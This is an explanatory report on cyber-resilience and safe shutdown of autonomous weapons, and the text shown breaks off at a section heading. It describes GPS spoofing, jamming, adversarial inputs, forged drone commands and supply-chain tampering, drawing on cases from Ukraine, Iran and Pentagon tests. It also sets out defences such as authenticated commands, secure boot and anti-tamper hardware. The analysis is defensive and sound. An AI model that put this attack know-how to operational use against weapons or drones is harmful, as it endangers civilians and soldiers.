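# Cyber-resilience and safe shutdown of autonomous weapons

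## What autonomous weapons are and how software exposes them to attack

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software does the work of a gunner or pilot by reading the sensors, determining which object is a target, steering towards it and setting off the warhead. An enemy who corrupts that software, or feeds it false information, may be able to stop the weapon, mislead it or turn it against someone else. Cyber-resilience is the ability to withstand, limit and recover from an attack that has got past the weapon's defences. Safe shutdown means removing the weapon's ability to attack without creating a new danger, and it matters a great deal who can order it.

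Cyber-resilience and safe shutdown conflict. The enemy can jam or imitate the radio link that lets a commander call off a strike, but without the link nobody can call it off.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this is autonomous even if an operator is supervising it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, so a missile sent after it is semi-autonomous even if it homes in by itself. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a missile sent to find any tank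 of that model in a valley is autonomous.

The United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) uses wording close to that of the United States. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still fits the description if a human set the target's parameters beforehand, which closes a loophole because someone always sets them.

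Neither wording is final. The UN text is only provisionally agreed, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Two kinds of drone fall outside both definitions. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches its camera feed and picks the target, however much software helps fly it. A drone that automates only navigation may fly hundreds of kilometres alone, but a person chose its destination. Outlook India, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that AI used purely for navigation does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous. A weapon can also be autonomous without sophisticated AI. For example, a ship's defensive gun that fires on any fast incoming object qualifies even if it uses no machine learning.

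Autonomy matters for security because an autonomous weapon has only the checks its designers built in to detect that something is wrong. A pilot, by contrast, can break off the attack on seeing a school on the screen where the map shows a depot.

### One weapon from launch to impact

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives on it. Suppose one recognises targets by itself and keeps a radio link to its crew. Security engineers say a component "trusts" an input when it acts on that input without an independent check, and this munition trusts many inputs before launch.

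Months before an autonomous weapon is used, its manufacturer buys chips and software libraries, engineers train its recognition software on thousands of images, and a technician installs the latest update. These steps make up the update and supply chain, and the weapon runs whatever they put into its memory. One bad component can therefore affect every weapon built with it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's general software rules, which took effect in September 2026, treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require teams to record the models and significant datasets they used.

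On the day of the mission, the crew uses an operator's station, often just a rugged laptop, to draw a search area, choose the types of target and set a time limit. The weapon follows the resulting mission file as if it matches what the crew wanted, and the station treats whoever logged in as one of the crew.

The fuze, which sets off the warhead, typically stays locked until it senses physical conditions that a real launch produces, such as hard acceleration followed by a certain time in flight. It relies on those conditions to unlock, and later on the flight computer's signal to detonate.

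In the air, the satellite-navigation receiver calculates the weapon's position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, which it treats as coming from satellites. Encryption helps verify the origin of military signals, but most civilian signals carry no proof of origin. Motion sensors can estimate position during a gap in reception, though their errors grow over time, and the weapon can also compare camera images of the ground with stored images.

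The datalink is the two-way radio link between the weapon and the station. The weapon uses it to send video and status reports, and the crew uses it to send orders, such as a new search area or an instruction to abort. How far the weapon should trust an order depends on authentication, the check that a message comes from an authorised source and has not been altered. Without authentication, anyone with a suitable radio and knowledge of the message format can pose as the crew.

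Over the search area, the sensors (a camera, perhaps an infrared imager) send images to the autonomy software, which includes a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort images into categories. The classifier gives each object a score for each category. If the score for a listed target type passes a threshold and the object lies inside the permitted area, the software selects the object and begins the dive. The classifier depends on the scene resembling its training images, and the area check depends on the navigation receiver. If the weapon has its own position wrong, it could attack people outside the permitted area.

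### Four things that people call hacking

Intrusion means getting into the software itself, for example through a tainted update or a flaw in how the weapon handles incoming messages. An intruder can change code or data, and the change may lie dormant until the weapon flies. Intrusion is the clearest case of a cyber operation, a hostile action that works through a system's software, data or digital links. It can lead to takeover, in which an unauthorised party gains control of what the weapon does.

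Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot pick it up. It alters nothing inside the weapon, which can receive the signal again when the jammer stops or the weapon flies out of the jammer's range.

Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Every program in the weapon may then work as intended and still guide it to the wrong place, because the programs relied on a false position.

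Crafted inputs exploit the way a classifier learns. Training gives it a boundary between categories such as "truck" and "tank" that differs from the one a person would draw. A pattern on a truck's roof can therefore make the classifier label it a tank while a person still sees a truck. Unlike an inflatable decoy tank, an older trick that also fools people, the pattern needs to fool only the classifier. The attacker can use it without breaking into the system or using a radio.

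Lumping these together leads to bad defences. Encrypting the datalink helps against forged orders but does nothing about a painted roof, and a stronger transmitter helps against jamming but not against a tainted update. The Department of Defense directive's definition of "failure" includes cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside human error and coding mistakes. That makes sense for a policy concerned with unintended engagements, whatever their cause, but an engineer has to separate the causes.

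### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers also classify attacks by the property that the victim loses. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. A Russian drone recovered in Ukraine lacked it. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone's computer was unencrypted and that investigators could still read the object-recognition code. Integrity means that nobody has altered information without permission. A weapon loses it if an intruder redraws the search area in the mission file to cover the owner's own troops. Availability means that a function works when someone needs it, and a weapon loses it if jamming blocks an abort order.

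Tampering with an autonomous weapon's software or data is usually worse than a leak, because a compromised weapon can kill the wrong people within minutes. Leaks still matter, since an enemy who can read the target-recognition code can study how to deceive it.

Safety and security failures can both make a weapon hit the wrong target, but they have different causes. Safety deals with accidents, such as a cracked solder joint or a tired operator's mistake, while security deals with adversaries, who look for weak points and choose when to attack. Much of safety engineering relies on probabilities that an adversary can change. Suppose a designer fits two navigation receivers, each of which fails at random on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both receivers fail together on one flight in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But if an enemy can broadcast a false signal that both receivers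 accept, the second receiver adds no protection, and the risk becomes the chance that the enemy tries multiplied by the chance that the signal works.

The risk grows when many weapons run the same software. A random fault usually affects one weapon, but a software flaw is in every copy, and an attacker can exploit it in all of them at once. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence of security. The Department of Defense directive accordingly asks for testing against "adaptive adversaries". It also says that minimising failure does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach by never engaging any target.

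### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators told The New York Times. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage of this drone and others like it, investigators found video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The memory held terrain images that could keep the drone on course, and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

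The rest of the account is a reconstruction. Operators are thought to have sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to find a target there, probably the propane tanks. The drone did not reach them. According to The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона*, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

The hardware is the strongest part of the evidence. Reporters saw two similar drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its own. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The missing antennas are weaker evidence because, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need them either. The case for autonomous targeting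 therefore depends heavily on the code, and the public account of that code comes from Ukrainian experts. Outlook India notes that the finding is not based on any public Russian confirmation. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that if the findings are correct, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

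Even then, whether the drone counts as autonomous is open to dispute. The case that it does looks stronger. If the software was searching for propane tanks as a class, the operators had chosen a place and a category, and under the US directive a general class of targets is not a specific group. The UN text supports the same reading. One could argue instead that the operators chose the target, the petrol station, and the software chose only the point of impact, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive.

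An earlier claim appears in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), which describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years before. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. Campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, say such weapons have been used in select instances but not widely rolled out.

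### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs its radio most at the end of the flight, when the pilot picks out the target and the pilot's signal is weakest. Signal strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Hills and buildings often block the pilot's signal as the drone descends, which gives the jammer a further advantage.

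One way to avoid radio jamming is to control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits range and can snag. The other is to move the pilot's tasks on board, which tends to happen in stages. First, cameras that match the terrain replace satellite navigation. Next, software takes over the final approach after an operator has marked the target. Meduza says that until now this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war. In the last stage, software also chooses the target. Jamming gives armies a reason to adopt each stage, but they can stop before the last one. Outlook India reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, operators of the country's new interceptor drones still select the target and give the order to engage.

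The speed of warfare also pushes militaries toward autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says the pace of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

A drone without a command link gives the enemy no link to jam and no radio orders to forge. It still depends on its camera, its classifier and everything its makers and crew loaded before take-off, so attackers target those instead. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. Without a link, nobody can recall the drone either. If the investigators are right about the missing antennas, the operators could call off the Zaporizhzhia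 drone only before they launched it.

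## What a hostile cyber operation can do to an autonomous weapon

The severity of an attack on an autonomous weapon depends less on the method (intrusion, jamming, spoofing or crafted inputs) than on what the attacker achieves. There are five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the attacker gains | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Video, positions, code or mission plans | Any influence on the weapon |
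| Disabling the weapon | A weapon that crashes, misses or never takes off | Any use of the weapon |
| Misleading the weapon | A weapon that acts on a false position or a wrongly labelled object | The power to give it a new task |
| Altering its software before use | Changed behaviour, possibly in every copy | The power to change plans after launch, unless the alteration also opens a link |
| Commanding the weapon | The power to choose what it does, and to choose again | Little that the real operator has |

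An attacker fully takes over a weapon only by commanding it, because this lets the attacker respond to events. An intruder who rewrites the target list before launch also directs the weapon, but only once, and cannot correct a mistake.

The table does not rank the outcomes by harm, because a misled weapon can kill as many people as one the enemy commands. One outcome can also lead to another. For instance, an enemy who reads a weapon's memory could find the keys that authenticate its orders and use them to command it.

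### Reading data

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from US Predator drones, using commercial software costing about $26. The Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft that sent its video over an unencrypted link. The militants could learn where the Americans were looking, and perhaps move before a strike, but US officials said they had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

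Armies and their suppliers still intercept video feeds from drones. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* reports that Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, uses intercepted feeds from Russian drones to check whether its own equipment worked. The company says its systems detected more than 11,500 drones over a year and neutralised about 7,500 of them, or 65%.

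An autonomous weapon may send no video, which leaves an attacker nothing to intercept in flight. The data worth reading is then in its memory, as it was in the crashed drone that Katola described.

### Moving an aircraft with false signals

The best-documented experiment in misleading a drone took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas team used false GPS signals to move a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about five feet long. The aircraft cost $80,000, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. The team did not modify the helicopter, which navigated by unauthenticated civilian GPS.

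The helicopter hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the team broadcast false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The helicopter's receiver accepted them, and the position it calculated began to drift. The autopilot flew the opposite way to correct a drift that had not happened. In the last three demonstrations the team forced the aircraft downwards, with a safety pilot standing by to stop it from going out of control.

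The helicopter had some protection against a false height because it measured altitude with its own altimeter and ignored the altitude from GPS. But its software still used the vertical speed from GPS, which let the false signals affect it. A second sensor is a safeguard only if the software does not also use the false signal elsewhere.

Shepard and colleagues concluded that an attacker can hijack a civilian drone, and University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the test the first unequivocal demonstration that this was technically feasible. By the definitions used here, the team misled the drone but did not command it. If the calculated position is 10 metres too far east, an autopilot holding a hover flies 10 metres west, so the aircraft's true position becomes its intended position minus the error. The attacker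 sets the error, but the intended position comes from the mission. An attacker who does not know the mission therefore controls only how far and in which direction the aircraft strays from its plan.

Shepard and colleagues acknowledged that fine control requires knowing the aircraft's position to within metres in real time, modelling its autopilot and guessing its route, and that making it crash is much easier. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) adds that the drone was unprotected and the conditions ideal. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues published the work in a peer-reviewed journal as *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes later tests of false GPS signals on commercial DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber,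 and lists other navigation aids and vision sensors among the obstacles to complete control.

An error in an autonomous weapon's calculated position shifts its search area by the same distance in the opposite direction. If the calculated position is 5 kilometres too far east, the weapon searches ground 5 kilometres west of the area the crew drew, and its classifier looks for listed targets there. The attacker has not chosen a target, but the weapon may still attack its owner's tanks if they are parked in the displaced area.

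### Iran and the missing drone

The Texas experiment had a real-world precedent. In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its American operators, which made it switch to autopilot and head for its base in Afghanistan by GPS. He said Iran then broadcast false coordinates so that the drone would land in Iran as if it had reached its base.

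Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS, which is extremely hard to imitate. They also reported a conjecture by other experts that the drone may have been programmed to fall back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signal. If so, Iran could have jammed the military signal and spoofed the civilian one. Nobody has shown publicly that the drone had such a fallback. The intact aircraft proves that Iran got hold of it, but is weak evidence for how Iran did so.

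By the engineer's account, Iran cut the link, which disabled remote control, and then gave the autopilot false information while the autopilot was following an instruction from the drone's American owners. Even if that account is right in every detail, Iran did not command the drone.

### Diverting attack drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has since used false navigation signals on a far larger scale. Most of the evidence concerns the Shahed and its Russian-made version, the Geran, which are long-range drones that carry a warhead on a one-way flight. A typical one flies to coordinates its crew loaded before launch. It is not an autonomous weapon, but an autonomous weapon that navigates by satellite would have the same weakness.

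Ukraine's air force counts a drone as "lost" when it fails to reach its target but was not shot down. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 Shahed-type drones, of which Ukraine shot down 78 and recorded 23, or 22%, as lost to electronic warfare. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) cites an analysis that put the share at 45% two months later. Both numbers come from the air force, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026) reports that its old method let drones drop out of the statistics when they crossed from one region to another.

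By December 2025 Ukrainian operators seemed to be using false altitudes as well. Axe (2025), in *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones*, inferred from videos shot around Odesa that some Shaheds had calculated an altitude higher than their real one and flown gently into the ground or the water. The title overstates this, because making a drone land this way disables it but does not let anyone control where it goes. That night the air force reported shooting down or suppressing 417 of 466 Shaheds, but did not separate those brought down by gunfire from those stopped by radio interference.

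The biggest claims concern Lima, a Ukrainian system that makes satellite receivers calculate a position in Peru. TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors* reports that Lima's maker, Cascade Systems, says the system diverted more than 10,000 drones and over 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. A commander in Night Watch, the military unit that helped develop Lima, says 33 of 62 Kinzhal ballistic missiles broke up after entering Lima's coverage. The New York Times visited the operators and could not confirm any of these figures. UA.News' *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Unit "Lima" Jams GPS Signals* notes that air force reports from the period mention missiles that failed to reach their targets, but this does not show why they failed. Mint reports that Ukraine will not say how often electronic warfare brings weapons down, and that its effects can be hard to distinguish from a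 fault in flight.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, gave a more modest estimate that about 40% of drones were diverted from Kyiv in early autumn 2026, according to Dima (2026), in *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești*. This is one official's estimate for one city over a few weeks, so it is limited evidence about the rest of the country. It deserves more weight than the manufacturer's total, though, because Beskrestnov has no product to sell and is quick to publicise the system's failures.

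All of these figures concern drones going astray. In December 2026 Beskrestnov said electronic warfare could neither shoot down nor redirect the drones then attacking Kyiv. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that they now strike wherever they happen to be. Ukrainian operators can knock a weapon off target but cannot choose where it lands, and Mint notes that interference can unintentionally send weapons into civilian areas. Lima also sometimes interferes with Ukraine's own drones.

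*How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's accusation that Russia deliberately steered Ukrainian drones onto NATO territory. If the accusation is right, Russia has misled drones to shift danger onto a third country, which takes only a rough push in the right direction. Hitting a particular building would require more precise control.

### Altering software before use

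Tampering before launch has the least public evidence of these outcomes, but it may be the most important for a weapon without a radio. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board mentioned "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion", meaning that someone may have slipped harmful components into the supply chain. Nobody has confirmed those suspicions.

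Much better evidence comes from outside the armed forces. Stuxnet, a malicious program, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites it to show that hostile code can do physical damage. She also describes how a flaw could stay hidden in a weapon until something triggers it. An attacker who prepared that trigger would not need access to the weapon in flight.

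Such an alteration to the software could disable the weapon by making its warhead fail, or mislead it by shifting the boundaries of its search area. If the hardware has a radio, the alteration could also install a hidden receiver, and the attacker could then take over the weapon by sending it orders.

### Has an enemy ever commanded one?

*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a hostile cyber operation against an autonomous weapon. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" says his unit sends Russian drones false commands while posing as their operator. For a time, the unit exploited the command for a drone to reconnect to its controller. The drone dropped its original link, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground.

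Here the drone carried out a command sent by an enemy, which is a failure of authentication and goes a step beyond the Texas experiment. But the unit found only one useful command, which disabled the drone. The officer did not claim that his soldiers could fly it somewhere else or use its explosives. The drone also depended on a human operator, so it was not autonomous.

None of these public cases shows an enemy commanding an autonomous weapon. Vignard's paper presents a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker turns such a weapon on civilians, infrastructure or the forces that deployed it.

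The lack of known takeovers is only somewhat reassuring. Few autonomous weapons have seen combat, so attackers have had few chances to take one over. An army that lost control of one would have good reason to keep quiet, and might not be able to tell a takeover from a malfunction. Attackers also have little need to take control. A soldier targeted by a drone wants to bring it down, and jamming or a forged disconnection does that without any understanding of the rest of its software.

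### What official testers found

Pentagon testers have got further in attacking weapon systems than any enemy is publicly known to have got. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed such tests. CyberScoop reports that between 2012 and 2017, the testers routinely found flaws that could make the mission fail in nearly all the weapon systems under development. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day.

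The testers used ordinary methods. GAO blamed basic problems such as poorly managed passwords and unencrypted communications, and found that the testers mostly went unnoticed. The Intercept (2018) describes one team that copied 100 gigabytes of data and another that made messages appear on the operators' screens asking them to insert two quarters to continue.

One team took control of the operators' terminals. It could see what the operators saw in real time and could manipulate the system. This result matters most for takeover because an attacker inside the operator's station can send properly authenticated orders without forging anything, and the weapon has no basis for rejecting them.

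Programme officials told GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. They were partly right, because a tester who starts on a base with access to its network has already got past the fence and the guards. AFCEA's *GAO*, an article from a military communications association, cites a system that kept out remote users but failed against insiders and "near-siders". Olejnik refers to a French military academy's report which argues that weapons have few points of entry and use unusual technology. These are reasons to expect a remote attack to be hard, but they give little reassurance about a bribed technician or a tainted update, and anyone who can reach the login can exploit a weak password.

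Vignard reports that Michael Gilmore, director of the Pentagon's own test office, had similarly concluded after a 2014 review that nearly all the weapons tested were significantly vulnerable to cyber-attack. A declassified briefing from 2021, which Olejnik cites, listed risks in a missile warning system, a tactical radio, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber, but the details remain classified.

Programmes have had years to fix the flaws found from 2012 to 2017, and the public findings do not show how many they fixed. GAO also did not identify the systems, so nobody outside the government can say whether any of them was autonomous. The findings still show that the people responsible for a weapon can be wrongly confident in its security.

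### What autonomy adds to the danger

Vignard accepts that autonomous weapons inherit all of these weaknesses, but she argues that autonomy makes some of them worse, first because no one is watching. If a weapon is working where communications have failed, its operators cannot tell whether it is behaving properly or someone has compromised it. Flaws can then go unnoticed for a long time. She gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug that went undetected in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years.

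People can easily overrate human supervision, though. The testers GAO described operated largely undetected in systems that had operators. A person who sees only what a compromised screen displays is not much of a check. The human advantage is greatest when an attack causes visibly absurd behavior, such as a drone diving at a school, and smallest when it changes a number in a file.

Her next concern is long deployment. The longer a weapon stays out, especially without contact, the more time an enemy has to find and exploit a flaw. If its owners learn of the flaw first, they may be unable to repair the software, recall the weapon or shut it down. This is a serious problem for an underwater vehicle or a sentry gun that stays in place for months, but a minor one for a munition that flies for half an hour. Even when flights are short, though, an enemy can recover a crashed weapon, study it for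 months and use what it learns against the next one.

An attack is harder to recognise when a weapon's behaviour is hard to explain. Engineers often cannot trace why a machine-learning system produced a particular output, and some of its best outputs are surprising. Vignard recalls a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts called "non-human". An operator who has grown used to odd but successful behaviour loses one of the signs that something is wrong. This problem applies only to weapons that use machine learning in the relevant functions, and not to a ship's defensive gun, which follows a rule that is easy to understand.

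Her remaining concern is a flaw shared by every copy of a weapon's software. Suppose an army has 100 weapons, and for each one there is a 5% chance that an enemy has a working way in. If the weapons run different software and the chances are independent, the army should expect to lose about five and will practically never lose all of them. If they all run the same software, the average loss is still five, but there is a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 100.

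Running several kinds of software would spread that risk, but Vignard points out that weapons would then find it harder to work together. There would also be more code to test and repair, whereas one update to common software can fix every weapon it reaches. Vignard also writes that after a single suspicious strike, an army might have to ground the whole class of weapon while it investigates, including those that were not attacked.

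Vignard acknowledges that other systems have shared flaws too, but autonomous weapons leave more decisions to the shared software. A bug in a remotely piloted fleet may freeze 100 pilots' screens, while the same bug in an autonomous fleet could affect how 100 weapons choose their targets, with no pilots to compare what they are seeing.

### What autonomy takes away

However, an autonomous weapon does not need a continuous communications link, and attackers have had more publicly known success against links than against any other target. One Ukrainian officer estimated to Mint that electronic warfare suppresses 70% to 95% of the radio-controlled drones his team detects in its sector of the front.

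A link can also fail because a company turns it off. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the cut-off was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, though it was unlikely to end the campaign. Software that could find supply trucks by itself would not have needed the connection.

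In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says that two layers of electronic warfare over Kyiv block Shaheds that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still get through. "Autonomous" here seems to mean only that the drone can fly without those signals. Murdoch (2026) describes one way to do this, navigating by stored pictures of the terrain, in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

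However, armies sometimes restore a weapon's link to its operator. Dima reports that Russia responded to Ukraine's false satellite signals by adding radio control, so that operators could guide drones to their targets in flight. Attacks on bridges and depots became more effective in October 2026, and Ukraine built a new system to jam the radio. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) had already described Shaheds with cameras, modems for adjusting their course in flight, and antennas that resist interference. A link improves accuracy, and Russia evidently thought this was worth exposing the drones to jamming again.

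Autonomy probably reduces what a distant enemy can do to a weapon already in the air. But the owner will find it harder to notice enemy interference through the camera or changes the enemy made to the software before launch, and cannot correct either without a link. Many designs combine software that can select targets with a link that the crew keeps for calling off the attack. Such a weapon can keep working when jammed, but its owner must also protect the receiver that accepts orders.

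## Hardening the weapon against intrusion

Hardening a weapon means designing it so that intrusion or tampering is less likely to succeed. For a weapon with a datalink, hardening starts at the receiver, because anyone within radio range can send the weapon a message.

### How a weapon checks an order

Suppose the crew of a loitering munition wants to call off an attack. Before take-off, they had used a cable to load the same secret key, a long random number, into the munition and the operator's station.

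When the operator presses "abort", the station writes a short message containing the order, the munition's identity and a counter that goes up with every message, here 1042. It then computes a tag by running the key and the message through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length and gives a completely different number if a single bit of the input changes. The station transmits the message and the tag, but never the key.

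The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the result matches the tag, the sender had the key and nobody altered the message on the way. The munition then compares the message's counter, 1042, with the highest one it has accepted, 1041. Since the new counter is higher, the munition carries out the order and stores the new number.

An enemy can try to forge an order or to replay a recording of a genuine one:

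| Message that arrives | Counter | Tag | What the munition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew's abort order | 1042 | Correct | Aborts and stores 1042 |
| An enemy's order to search a new area | 1043 | Wrong, because the enemy lacks the key | Discards it |
| An enemy's recording of the abort order | 1042 | Correct | Discards it, because 1042 is no longer higher than the stored number |

MAVLink, a messaging protocol that many small drones use, offers a similar scheme. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies a 256-bit key and a tag made of the first 48 bits of a hash. The counter is a timestamp in units of 10 microseconds, and the receiver discards any message more than a minute behind its own clock. This time limit prevents an attack that a plain counter would miss, in which an enemy blocks the original message and delivers a recording of it much later.

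An enemy without the key can still guess the tag. A tag of *t* bits has 2^*t* possible values, so each guess has one chance in 2^*t* of being right, or one in about 281 trillion for 48 bits. An enemy who sent 1,000 forgeries a second throughout a half-hour flight would make 1.8 million guesses and have about one chance in 156 million of success. With a 16-bit tag, which has only 65,536 possible values, the same enemy could expect to succeed in about a minute.

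These odds assume a random key. MAVLink also lets operators generate the key from a typed phrase, and an enemy who has recorded one signed message can test likely phrases on a fast computer without transmitting anything.

### When authentication does not help

A correct tag proves only that the sender had the key. If an enemy steals the key, the enemy's orders will pass the same checks as the crew's. An intruder who takes over the operator's station, as the Pentagon's testers did, does not need to steal the key.

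Jamming defeats the purpose differently. Authentication still keeps out false orders, but the crew's abort order never arrives.

Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving every weapon its own, because with a shared key one captured weapon exposes the whole fleet. Public-key signatures offer better protection. The station signs orders with a private key, and the weapon carries only the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. Someone who takes the weapon apart therefore finds nothing that could be used to forge an order. However, a typical signature has 512 bits, and the added length matters on a slow, jam-resistant link. The private key also becomes a more valuable target, so it is important to decide who should hold it.

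### Secure boot and signed updates

Checking orders is pointless if an enemy has replaced the program that checks them. Secure boot guards against this. When the weapon powers up, its processor runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software before starting it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the flight and targeting software. If someone has changed even one byte of a piece, its check fails and the computer does not start it. Signed updates apply the same check when a technician loads a new version, and a signature on the mission file can stop anyone from redrawing the search area after the crew has approved it.

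These checks keep out software from an infected maintenance laptop, but they do not remove flaws from genuine software. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program can leave the stored copy unchanged, so the checks still pass. An enemy could also install an old version that the manufacturer signed before discovering a flaw in it. Designers prevent this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase, although the army then cannot return to the old version if the new one malfunctions.

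The manufacturer is a more serious weak point. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had inserted malicious code into the system that the American company SolarWinds used to build its software. SolarWinds then signed the result, and thousands of customers installed it. A weapon with perfect secure boot would have accepted an update like that. To defend against this, a separate team can rebuild each release from the source code and compare it with the manufacturer's version. This exposes tampering on the build machine, but not malicious code already in the source.

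### Protecting a weapon that the enemy has captured

Enemies recover and examine some weapons that fail to explode. Anti-tamper hardware makes these weapons harder to read or alter. The designer encrypts the memory and keeps the decryption key inside a protected chip, perhaps under a fine wire mesh that breaks if someone drills through it. Sensors can also detect unusual light, voltage or temperature. When one of them trips, the chip erases the key, which leaves the rest of the memory unreadable. Erasing a 256-bit key is almost instantaneous, whereas overwriting gigabytes of terrain images and code could take minutes.

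A good laboratory can still defeat the tamper protection, especially if it has several captured copies and is willing to ruin some. It may be able to work out a key from tiny variations in the chip's power consumption. Key erasure also creates a hazard. If turbulence or a faulty sensor triggers it in flight, a weapon that shares a secret key with its station can no longer verify an abort order. Using a public key to verify the order avoids this problem, because a public key isn't secret and doesn't need to be erased.

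Encryption would also hide evidence. The case for autonomous targeting at Zaporizhzhia depends heavily on code that investigators could read.

### Satellite navigation with proof of origin

Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, gives civilian users a weaker form of the protection that encryption gives military signals. A Galileo satellite broadcasts a tag for its navigation data and reveals the key for that tag only later. A forger therefore learns the key too late to use it, provided the receiver already knows the approximate time.

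Galileo's authentication tag covers the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit, but the calculated position also depends on when signals arrive. An enemy can record real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, so that the receiver calculates the wrong position even though the tags are correct. Encrypted military signals are vulnerable to the same attack. Neither system protects against jamming, and an enemy has more reason to jam if the receiver then falls back on unauthenticated signals, as some experts suspected the drone that Iran captured had done.

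### Containing a breach

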